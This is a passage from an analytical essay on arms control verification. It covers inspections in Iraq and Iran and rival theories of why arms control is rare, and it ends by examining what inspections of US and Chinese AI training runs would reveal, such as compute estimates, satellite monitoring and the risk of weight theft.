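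Coe and Vaynman are right about the imbalance, but they overlook this procedure when they write that the deal provided for no monitoring of military facilities. They attribute the imbalance to what else inspectors would see. Inspectors would see little else at a centrifuge plant, but inspecting a base where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, a step in designing a bomb, would also have given the United States targets for a future war. They cite a newspaper article that the political scientist Austin Long published that year, "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

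This explanation is plausible, but it leaves out the danger of revealing details of the nuclear programme itself. Coe and Vaynman focus on what else an inspector learns. Iran's programme was a likely target, so a list of centrifuge halls could be dangerous even if it revealed nothing about tanks or air defences. Iran accepted that risk in 2015, presumably because satellites already showed where its big plants were and because it thought the deal made an attack less likely.

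The 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed for reasons other than inspections. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and in February 2021 it ended the additional access the deal had given inspectors. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants under Iran's older obligations but could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops.

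### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes hit the three main sites that inspectors visited regularly: the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel also bombed an unfinished reactor near Arak and two centrifuge workshops, in Karaj and Tehran, that inspectors had monitored until 2021.

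The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) lists the targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and military airfields. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were hit in that war too, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

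Iran made two accusations against the IAEA. Shortly before the first attack, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents. They said the documents showed the agency passing the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which later killed some of them. After the attack, Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for it. The agency had issued a damning report on 31 May 2025, and on 12 June, the day before the bombing, its governing board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

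The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, stood by the report and denied that it had given cover for military action. Only the first accusation concerns a leak, because a critical report can give an attacker a pretext without revealing anything about the location of targets.

### Did inspection data guide the strikes?

Nobody has published evidence for Iran comparable to Arkin's account of the inspection folders in Iraq. No outside body appears to have authenticated the documents about the scientists, and even if they are genuine, they concern people rather than buildings.

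The attackers also had other ways to find the sites. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, before inspectors had been there. The American, British and French leaders revealed Fordow in 2009 from their own intelligence. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the strikes that two American specialists had spent more than 15 years studying Fordow, including the ventilation shafts at which the bombs were aimed. The attackers hit the centrifuge workshops more than four years after inspectors lost access to them. Much of what Israel and the United States struck in both wars, from missile sites to the supreme leader, was never open to inspectors, so they did not need the IAEA to find Natanz.

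Inspections may still have helped the strikes in a smaller way. Inspectors had walked through underground halls that no satellite could photograph, and they knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran kept at each site. The agency shared some of this information with its member states in regular reports, which routinely reached the press. These reports might have helped a planner choose which hall to hit first. It remains unproven that inspection data guided the strikes, and they probably did not depend on it.

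### Did Iran believe that it had?

Iran has behaved like a state that fears inspectors. In July 2025 it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2026 it had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to ensure that such information was not "disclosed, misused or exploited". PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect.

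This is more convincing than Russia's complaint about its bomber bases, because Iran restricted access after the strikes, whereas Russia had shut inspectors out before its bases were attacked. Iran has also been more selective than Russia. It let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September 2026. The plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so it has little to do with fears about a bomb.

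But Iran's refusal to allow inspections makes sense whether or not it thinks the agency leaked in 2025. An inspector at Fordow today would learn which halls survived and perhaps where the uranium went, and even an honest inspector's findings would be valuable to anyone planning another strike. Iran might also want to hide plans to use the uranium, or to use access as a bargaining chip. The evidence suggests that Iran fears what inspections might reveal now. It is much harder to tell whether its leaders believe that earlier inspections helped target the bombs, because they would have reason to allege this even if they didn't believe it.

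A firm promise not to attack would help distinguish these motives. If Iran had reason to trust the promise and still barred inspectors from the damaged sites, it would seem more likely to be hiding something. Iran has promised to resume full inspections once the "legal and actual conditions" allow, a phrase vague enough to permit almost any course it chooses.

### What outsiders no longer know

The third claim, that losing inspections made others less sure about Iran's programme, has strong support. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to do so for 17 months.

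Part of the uncertainty comes from the bombing, which may have buried some of the uranium or led Iran to move it. Inspectors could not have kept perfect track of material under a collapsed tunnel, but they could have checked the undamaged stores, taken samples and questioned staff. The agency says it is ready to start at short notice.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers on the agency's board accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026. The month before, Grossi had told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Like the American argument over New START, this legal point does little to ease the fear of another attack. The agency's request that Iran consider "incremental steps", reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards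 inspections*, is more promising, since it could mean starting with the inspections least useful to an attacker.

The clearest loss is at Isfahan, where Iran told the agency in June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due to visit, and they had to cancel. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material.

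## Rival explanations for the rarity of arms control

Other causes besides the trade-off helped keep Iraq and Iran from lasting deals. By 1998 the United States wanted Saddam Hussein gone whether or not he had weapons, and in 2018 it left a nuclear agreement that Iran was complying with. Scholars have used causes like these to explain why arms control is rare in general. Some of their explanations compete with Coe and Vaynman's theory, while others fill gaps in it.

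### Opponents at home

Before a government signs a treaty, it has to decide whether the monitoring would be adequate. Gallagher argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that no technical calculation can settle this, because how much cheating matters depends on what people believe about the other side's intentions and the uses of nuclear weapons, and evidence rarely changes those beliefs.

The American standard for verification has tightened accordingly. In the 1960s, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin thought satellites were good enough if they could catch militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. Paul Nitze, a negotiator on the INF Treaty, gave a similar definition in the 1980s, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. During the talks on the next treaty, Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should detect patterns of marginal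 violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

A politician who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can exploit a shifting standard. Gallagher describes opponents who make technical claims that nobody can disprove and set ratification conditions that the other country is sure to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman reply that these fights are bitter only because the trade-off is severe. Without it, each government could accept whatever inspections the other side's hawks demanded and lose nothing. In their worked example, an official who thinks a new weapon would be worth 5 to B needs a detection chance of about 0.08, while one who thinks it would be worth 9 needs about 0.77. B can satisfy both by agreeing to 0.77 if openness is harmless, but if B cannot safely go beyond 0.4, the hawks and doves will disagree about whether that is enough.

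This is a good answer to hawks who want a well-monitored treaty, but not to people who want no treaty at all. The INF Treaty supports Coe and Vaynman, since Washington narrowed its own inspection plan to protect American secrets. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 supports Gallagher. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, even though negotiators had agreed on inspections and governments had therefore found a degree of openness they could accept. Gallagher writes that hopes of American ratification faded again after the hard fight over New START.

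A State Department panel under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer saw in the early 1950s that the two problems were connected. According to Gallagher, it recommended monitoring that could detect major violations without requiring more openness than Moscow could tolerate. It also wanted a sustained effort to persuade Americans that nuclear superiority would not keep them safe for long.

### Rivals who want opposite things

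Arms control may be rare because there is usually no deal that both sides would accept. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to replace it, so a treaty would serve no common goal. Borrowing a paradox from the strategist Colin Gray, Trachtenberg adds that the United States could easily agree on limits with Britain but doesn't need any, and cannot agree on them with the states whose weapons it fears. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) goes further, claiming that faith in mutually beneficial agreements has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage over a century.

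John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* is less gloomy. Maurer agrees that governments often negotiate for advantage, hoping to restrain a dangerous rival more than themselves, and cites cases as old as Rome's disarmament of Carthage. But the agreements that succeeded usually served several purposes at once. The 1972 treaty on missile defences appealed to Americans whether they wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an edge over Moscow.

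Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state determined to gain superiority should want to do so as cheaply as possible. If two navies expect a building race to end at a ratio of five ships to three, they can agree to that ratio by treaty and save the money, roughly as the United States and Japan did in 1922.

In their model, however, the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Some things don't seem divisible in this way. No settlement could have left Saddam only partly in power, and it is hard to say how much influence over the world order would satisfy China.

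The reply still holds in part despite this objection. Suppose that two states will eventually fight over an island that neither will share, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined military spending. If one plans to spend $150 billion and the other $100 billion, the odds are 60 to 40. A treaty that held them to $75 billion and $50 billion would leave the odds unchanged and save them $125 billion in total. They could sign it without settling their quarrel, as long as they agreed on how the arms race would turn out.

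The two sides may well disagree about the odds. If one expects odds of 60 to 40 and the other expects even odds, no ratio will satisfy both unless the savings make up the difference. A rich state may also want an arms race because a poorer rival can't afford one. Coe and Vaynman's reply assumes that each side cares about its own costs, but a government trying to exhaust its rival counts the rival's savings as a loss. I think their model handles this version of the argument worst, and this version doesn't require a dispute over world order.

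Governments may also fail to notice what they lose without arms control agreements. According to Perry World House's analysis, leaders saw how much they might lose only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nothing comparable has happened since. Officials also hold back from talks, according to the analysis, because looking eager invites the other side to ask for concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

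Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American officials hoped that limiting defences would discourage a Soviet missile build-up, but the largest build-up of missiles that could strike American forces came afterwards. This is a fair criticism of the treaty's results, but the two rivals did agree on a limit, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Trachtenberg says only that "meaningful" arms control is impossible, and a strict enough definition of "meaningful" would exclude every treaty that rivals have signed.

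Opposed aims also fail to explain the timing of agreements. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that states have reached agreements in bad times as well as good, and cite the INF Treaty as one reached in a tense period. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, suggests one reason. Although the superpowers were rivals, both feared that challenges to their joint dominance could lead to war between them, and they used arms control partly to contain those challenges.

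### Unsettled politics as an opening

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that each side's doubts about the other probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the INF Treaty. The book opens in Miami on 10 September 1987, when President Reagan's advisers met to settle how much verification the treaty needed and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections.

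The book describes two paths to a treaty. In the first, which Vaynman calls hedging, states that trusted each other enough to rely on informal restraint become less sure of each other, perhaps because one has a new leader. They then write the arrangement down and add light monitoring, such as data exchanges. In the second, called risking, a state that was almost certain its rival would cheat becomes unsure enough to try a closely inspected deal.

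An invented example shows how the same change in certainty can produce such different treaties. Suppose that under informal restraint a state gains 12 if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Under a lightly monitored treaty, it gains 11 or loses 12. Under a closely inspected treaty, it gains only 6 because inspectors expose secrets, but loses only 4 because they limit the damage from cheating. Having no arrangement is worth 0.

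| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Close inspection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | 8.7 | 5.0 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −4.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | Close inspection |
| 90% | −16.8 | −9.7 | −3.0 | No arrangement |

Hedging is the move from 10% to 30%, and risking is the move from 90% to 50%. If the trade-off worsens, so that exposure lowers the value of close inspection by another 3 whatever the rival does, the inspected treaty is worth −2 at 50%, and the rivals remain without a deal however unsettled their politics are. Hedging remains possible because it never required inspectors.

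Vaynman's theory therefore amends the earlier one by adding an explanation of timing. It still treats the exposure of secrets as a drawback of monitoring, and the book quotes Secretary of State George Shultz weighing the intrusiveness of inspections against American security in February 1988. The explanation of timing fits the INF Treaty well, since the Soviet leadership had changed while the missile plants still held the same secrets.

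Volatility is less useful for explaining why arms control is rare. Leadership changes and protests are common, but Vaynman counts only about 225 agreements in three centuries. Some of those are limits that victors imposed on the defeated, or agreements between states on fairly good terms. Upheaval also doesn't always lead to an agreement. Britain offered permanent supervision after Germany's change of government in 1933, but no treaty followed. Vaynman claims only an average effect, so one failure does not refute the theory. In the book, Vaynman also sets aside the question of whether rivals gain from arms control at all, and so does not try to answer Trachtenberg.

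### What happens after detection

All this assumes that detecting violations helps deter them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. His January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", raised the same problem.

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) summarises the answer: a violator may frighten the injured state out of reacting, find a way round the reaction or put up with it. Public attention worldwide fades quickly, and the injured government may not want to endanger its other policies.

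Iklé distinguished restorative military measures, which rebuild the balance that would have existed without a treaty, from punitive ones, which go further. Restoration seemed a weak deterrent because a state that cheats undetected gains, while one that gets caught is no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé summarized the cheater's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured state must be willing to spend more on weapons than it would have spent without the treaty.

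The bargaining model partly addresses this, because a state caught cheating also loses its reward for complying. Restoring the pre-treaty situation is therefore enough to deter cheating if the treaty was worth something to that state.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A always responds when it detects cheating. If A acted on only half of the cheating it detected, the chance of detection needed to deter B in the worked example would rise from 0.29 to about 0.58. If A acted on less than about 29% of it, even perfect detection would not deter B, and the deal would fail even though inspectors learned nothing of military use. Coe and Vaynman's claim that harmless inspection always makes a deal possible therefore depends on A responding reliably.

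An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) ranks verification below enforcement and political relations. France had an enforcement problem in the early 1930s, when it doubted that it could punish Germany without British and American help. Enforcement is harder in treaties with many members, because one member's cheating may threaten only its neighbours. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's.

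The superpowers' record suggests that weak enforcement was not their main obstacle to arms control. In October 1983 the national security adviser, William Clark, sent Reagan an article by a senator under the heading *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* (Clark, 1983). Egel and Vaynman note that Moscow developed the SS-25 and encrypted missile test data in breach of SALT II, and built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defences. They say that neither agreement collapsed as a result, but this understates the effect, since Reagan stopped observing SALT II's limits in 1986 partly because of Soviet violations. Washington still signed the INF Treaty the next year, before Moscow had corrected these violations. It presumably thought the violations were too small to shift the military balance, or that the new treaty's inspections would work better.

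### Evidence that a state cannot show

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose violations but keep quiet to protect their sources and methods. Punishing a violator often requires persuading other governments that it cheated, but the proof may come from an agent or a tapped cable that the detecting state would lose by revealing the evidence. This explanation concerns the monitoring state's secrets rather than those of the state being monitored.

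An international body can help if it can receive intelligence in confidence and act on it. Using data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Members that supply intelligence also gain some quiet influence over the agency. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) treats such sharing as critical to verification but risky for both sides. It went badly in Iraq, where UNSCOM depended on American eavesdropping.

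Governments sometimes hide another state's cheating to avoid encouraging more of it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a well-informed state that discovers a violation and must decide whether to publicise it. Publicity helps if pressure can make the violator stop. Otherwise, it may lead other states to break the rule too, either because they learn that violations are common and carry little shame, or because the violator's neighbours learn that they face a new threat. Declassified American documents fit this pattern. US leaders concealed what they knew about other states' nuclear programmes when they thought the programmes were irreversible and likely to set off others, and otherwise shared it.

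Syria's secret reactor shows how long evidence can stay hidden. The head of Israeli intelligence told the White House about it in April 2007, according to The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September. American officials did not give a background briefing on the reactor until 24 April 2008, according to Schulte. By the time IAEA inspectors arrived that June, Syria had bulldozed much of a hill over the remains and put up a new building. Protecting sources may have been one reason for the silence, but Israel also did not want to warn Syria of an air strike.

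The disclosure dilemma matters most for closed deals, which rely on intelligence that governments are reluctant to reveal. A state may know that its rival is cheating and still be unable to rally support. Egel and Vaynman point out that information gathered under a treaty is easier to share, and that the United States used information from Open Skies flights to address Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. States therefore have a reason to want cooperative monitoring even when their satellites are good, which makes the transparency–security trade-off harder to avoid.

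The dilemma was milder between the two superpowers, because each could respond alone and raise complaints privately in the commission that SALT I set up. It is worse when the accuser needs allies. Roberts recalls that many American allies did not believe the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" allegations that Moscow and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the accused state.

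### Weaknesses in the test

To find out how often the trade-off prevents treaties, a researcher would need a list of the deals that rivals could have made, including those that nobody proposed. Coe and Vaynman consider almost the full range of possible deals for Iraq and for the years between the world wars. There were far more possible deals during the Cold War, and for that period they concentrate on two pairs of negotiations.

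Vaynman's data set of agreements does not fill the gap, because a list of treaties leaves out attempts that failed. A researcher studying volatility can compare years with and without a treaty because the dates of leadership changes are on record, but nobody has a similar yearly record of how dangerous inspections would have been. Most rivals never open serious talks, and the years without talks can be cited as evidence for every theory described here.

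Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was by what officials said. The risk of spying is a convenient excuse for refusing an agreement, because it sounds prudent and is hard to disprove. Russia's belated complaint about its bomber bases may have been an excuse of this kind. Even in an internal paper, an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can cite the risk of spying. A stronger test would be to have engineers list what inspectors would see at particular sites under a particular draft treaty, without telling the engineers whether the talks succeeded.

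*Dual Use Deception* comes closest to a systematic count because it includes technologies that no treaty limits. It found that states usually limited weapons that outsiders could easily recognise and usually did not limit the others. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time if the episodes were independent, but some technologies appear twice, so they are not fully independent.

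The same data give much less support to Coe and Vaynman's addition, the danger of exposure, than to the old idea that cheating is hard to detect. States reached agreements in 5 of the 8 episodes in which the technology had few uses and in 14 of the 21 in which it had many, almost the same rate. Coe and Vaynman could fairly answer that exposure should matter only when a deal needs inspectors. Among the technologies that are hard to recognise, those with many uses did come under fewer agreements, but that difference rests on only 11 episodes and on the disputed classification of chemistry and biology.

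*Dual Use Deception*, *Enemies in Agreement* and Egel and Vaynman's article all share an author with the original theory. Carnegie and Carson's formal work is more independent, but it concerns what states do with evidence of cheating, not whether they admit inspectors. Researchers with no stake in the result could recode the technologies or test Coe and Vaynman's prediction about rivals with open societies. The second test would have to compare only pairs of adversaries, because open societies that are already friendly have little reason to limit their weapons.

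### The cases compared

In most of the historical cases, the trade-off explains the kind of monitoring that states accepted or refused better than it explains why they wanted a deal or gave one up.

| Case | What the trade-off helps explain | What it leaves to another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Why limits on large warships needed no inspectors | The wish to save money and fix fleet ratios; Japan's later exit |
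| Land and air talks, 1932–34 | British and American reluctance to admit inspectors | French doubts about enforcement; Germany's departure |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Soviet refusal of inspectors | Soviet inferiority in numbers; doubts about American sincerity |
| SALT I, 1972 | Why it limited silos but not stored or mobile missiles | Rough parity; the omission of bombers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspection at the factory gate and the limits on scanning | Gorbachev's rise and the politics of both capitals |
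| New START, 2022–23 | Possibly a wartime fear of exposure | Russian pressure over Ukraine |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–89 | American refusal to open spacecraft to inspection | Both sides' plans for their own weapons |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Managed access | The end of the Cold War; industry's consent |
| Biological weapons, 1972 and 2001 | Part of the American case against visits | Low military demand in 1972; company secrets and American politics in 2001 |
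| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Obstruction around Saddam's guards from 1996 | No reliable reward for complying; the American aim of regime change |
| Iran since 2015 | Narrow access to military bases; closed sites after the strikes | American withdrawal in 2018; possible Iranian bargaining or concealment |

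## What inspections of AI development would expose

None of these cases involved AI, so applying the theory to AI requires a hypothetical agreement. Suppose the United States and China promise to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁶ operations and to let each other check. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Each side could still train whatever it liked. Daley examines a deal of this kind, in which both governments keep developing AI but want warning of what the other is about to build.

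### A month on 100,000 chips

The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, is a common unit for measuring computing power. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the capacity of data centres, gives the chip's maximum speed as about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If each runs at a fifth of its maximum speed, or 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, then 100,000 of them perform 4×10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

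Such a cluster is a large industrial plant. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put its power demand at about 150 megawatts. But a developer could use 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 and finish in about 289 days, drawing perhaps 15 megawatts.

### From counting chips to reading code

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the monitor's job in two. The monitor has to confirm that declared runs were what the other side said they were. It also has to confirm that there were no undeclared ones, either in data centres it knows about or in hidden ones. For the 10²⁶ rule, that means asking for roughly five kinds of information:

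| What the monitor checks | How it helps | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Sets a ceiling on what the site could compute | How much computing power the state could mobilise |
| Power use over time | Shows whether the chips were busy when no run was under way | When projects start, stop and fail |
| Network links between chips | Shows how many chips could work on one model | Bottlenecks, and the parts whose loss would halt the work |
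| Logs of use | Show who used the chips and for how long | Military and intelligence users; the pace of a laboratory's experiments |
| The workload itself | Shows whether the computation was the declared one | Training methods, data and the finished model |

Most of the third column follows Daley, who adds that even routine records become revealing when a rival has enough of them. A series of outage reports might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific publications, these reports might also show when the next model is due.

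Inspections lower in the table expose more, and it is hard for a monitor to rely only on those near the top. Chips use electricity whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that classifying a workload from data on hardware use is very difficult, even when nobody is trying to disguise it. A monitor who doubts the logs will therefore want to see the code, the data or the model.

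Harack and colleagues worry much less about human visitors. Someone who walks through a data centre without instruments sees the layout, equipment and cables, which is roughly what an inspector would have come to see. They think the trade-off for physical inspections is therefore very promising, since the superpowers managed visits to far more sensitive places under the INF Treaty. They seem right about the model itself, which a visitor can't learn by looking at the servers. But Daley counts the cabling as a secret because it shows where the bottlenecks are. Visits also can't replace the more revealing checks, because the world has millions of AI chips, too many for inspectors to examine often.

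### Why a stolen model is different from an observed missile

The American inspectors at Votkinsk learned the length of a missile's second stage, but they would have needed a factory like the one at Votkinsk to build the missile. An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fits on a portable drive.

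In Coe and Vaynman's account, the monitor mostly learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race, such as the thickness of a shelter door. But a monitor that copied an AI model's weights would gain the host's capability at once, in peacetime and for almost nothing. Expelling the inspectors would not undo the theft. The host might not even notice it, because the original file would still be there, and so might never punish the monitor.

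Stolen model weights would be of limited use. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so a state short of chips would gain less from a stolen one. A state whose own models are just as good would also gain little. The leader therefore has more to fear than the follower from an inspection that exposes weights. Weights go out of date as better models appear, while a stolen training method might also help the thief build the next model.

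Company secrets and military secrets largely coincide in AI, because private companies build the most capable models and armed forces use them, whereas in the chemical weapons talks they were mostly separate problems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to build military tools on their models. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had put its Claude model into a top-secret environment to help the American nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks. An inspector who learned how such a company trains its models would learn both a trade secret and a military secret.

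### A list of sites is also a list of targets

A state that fears losing an AI race might try to sabotage the leader. The means could range from cyber attacks and special forces to missile strikes. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), thinks the smaller, deniable ones would be the hardest to deter. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal from some strategists, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Teague and colleagues observe that such a policy depends on being able to find the rival's computing power, which a monitor must also do.

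An official list of sites would add little about the largest data centres, which anyone can already find, just as Israel and the United States knew about Natanz without help from inspectors. Inside information about these sites would matter more, such as which hall holds the switches or how many spare transformers there are. A list would add more about smaller military clusters, whose locations may still be secret. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist giving the location of every chip, partly because locations would help someone plan a cyber attack in peacetime. They advise governments not to put AI chips and sensitive military equipment on the same site.

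Mueller mentions the idea that the United States might deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, to reassure China that it could respond if the United States misused its lead. This resembles the case in the bargaining model where a state complies because inspections have exposed it to attack, a deal that held by a very thin margin. Mueller also doubts that the American AI sector could easily be made vulnerable enough, since it is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

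### What satellites show, and what they miss

Outsiders can already learn a lot about AI data centres without anyone's consent. *Colossus 2*, an Epoch AI profile updated in August 2026, describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates from satellite and drone pictures and a company filing that the data centre has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. It also tracks construction of the cooling equipment and the gas turbines across the state border.

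China publishes less, but its sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, treats coloured blurs over spinning fans, water vapour above cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that buildings were running. It estimates that the site's computing power is equal to that of 81,000 H100s.

The last two columns of this table assume that the chips at both sites also run at a fifth of their maximum:

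| Site | Computing power (in H100s) | Power for computing equipment | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Share of a year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical cluster | 100,000 | about 150 MW | 29 days | 8% |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 36 days | 10% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 2.6 days | 0.7% |

As the last column shows, a monitor could account for 99% of what Colossus 2 computed in a year and still miss a run above the threshold. Satellite estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. For a site as large as Colossus 2, that margin is several hundred megawatts, more than the whole hypothetical cluster uses, though in this case the company's filing narrows it. Errors can be larger. Epoch AI's analysts first estimated 1.5 gigawatts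 for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they mistook one kind of cooler for another.

Epoch AI's database misses some sites altogether. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had covered only 13 American sites, with about 15% of the total. Sites below 100 megawatts are still harder to find, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Intelligence agencies presumably find more than a research group that buys commercial pictures, though nobody outside the agencies knows how much more.

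Even a perfect picture of a building would not show what the chips inside were doing. Unlike a missile silo, an AI chip has many uses. The same chips can train a model, serve a chatbot or analyse intelligence, and the cooling fans run in every case. Three companies use Colossus 2, and a single site can divide its chips among many jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its chips without better information, such as customer records. For AI rules in general, Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to help check declarations, but not to be enough on their own.

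A closed deal on training runs therefore looks unachievable unless spies can reliably see inside the other side's data centres. Harack and colleagues doubt they can, because security practices change and access that works one year may fail the next.

### If the lead could be decisive

The more a state could gain by breaking the rule, the more monitoring the rule needs. In the bargaining model's worked example, the necessary chance of detection rose to about 0.77 when being newly armed was worth nearly the whole prize. An undeclared run that gave its owner lasting superiority would be similar.

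In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with a fast-arming state is possible only if reports and responses are faster than the arming. At Colossus 2, monthly reports could arrive weeks after an undeclared run had finished. Daley makes the same point about an AI model that its owner has already trained and copied, because detecting it then is too late to provide a warning, though it still provides information. A monitor would need nearly continuous data from a site the size of Colossus 2, and those data also reveal the most.

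Experts disagree about whether a decisive lead is possible. Vaynman and Volpe, who also have a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the United States and China to reach major milestones at about the same time, and think any lead would be too uncertain to tempt the country ahead into dramatic action. In another chapter, James Fearon, whose work on war was the starting point for Coe and Vaynman's theory, argues that even a huge advantage in AI would not make it safe to invade a state with nuclear weapons. If they are right, the temptation to cheat is real but limited. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe, and many people in the industry have reasons to tell them that the first to build very advanced AI will win everything.

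That belief would make a deal harder. The deal would require more transparency because cheating would bring a greater advantage, but the host could safely allow less because a stolen model or training method would be more valuable to the monitor. Daley's more basic objection is that a state that thinks it is about to win decisively has little reason to sign an agreement whose purpose is to warn its rival.

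### Whether AI is in the dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* puts AI in the "dead zone", the category of technologies that are both hard to recognise as weapons and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect AI to become part of so many weapons and products that inspecting one algorithm could reveal information about many others.

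Vaynman and Volpe's later chapter applies this to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors at an isolated nuclear plant see little else of military use, but they think inspectors checking a large AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. They conclude that the harm to security would inevitably outweigh the benefits. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI systems look different from civilian ones.

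This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI but a weaker one against the 10²⁶ rule. The rule covers every large training run, so a monitor doesn't have to decide whether a model is military. Requiring developers to declare these runs also would not wreck the economy, unlike the ban on all motor vehicles that Coe and Vaynman considered. But the monitor would still have to tell training from other uses of the same chips, which is hard to do from outside, and the rule would not make AI less widely used. Vaynman and Volpe also have no past case that resembles limits on computing power, because they left semiconductors out of their data.

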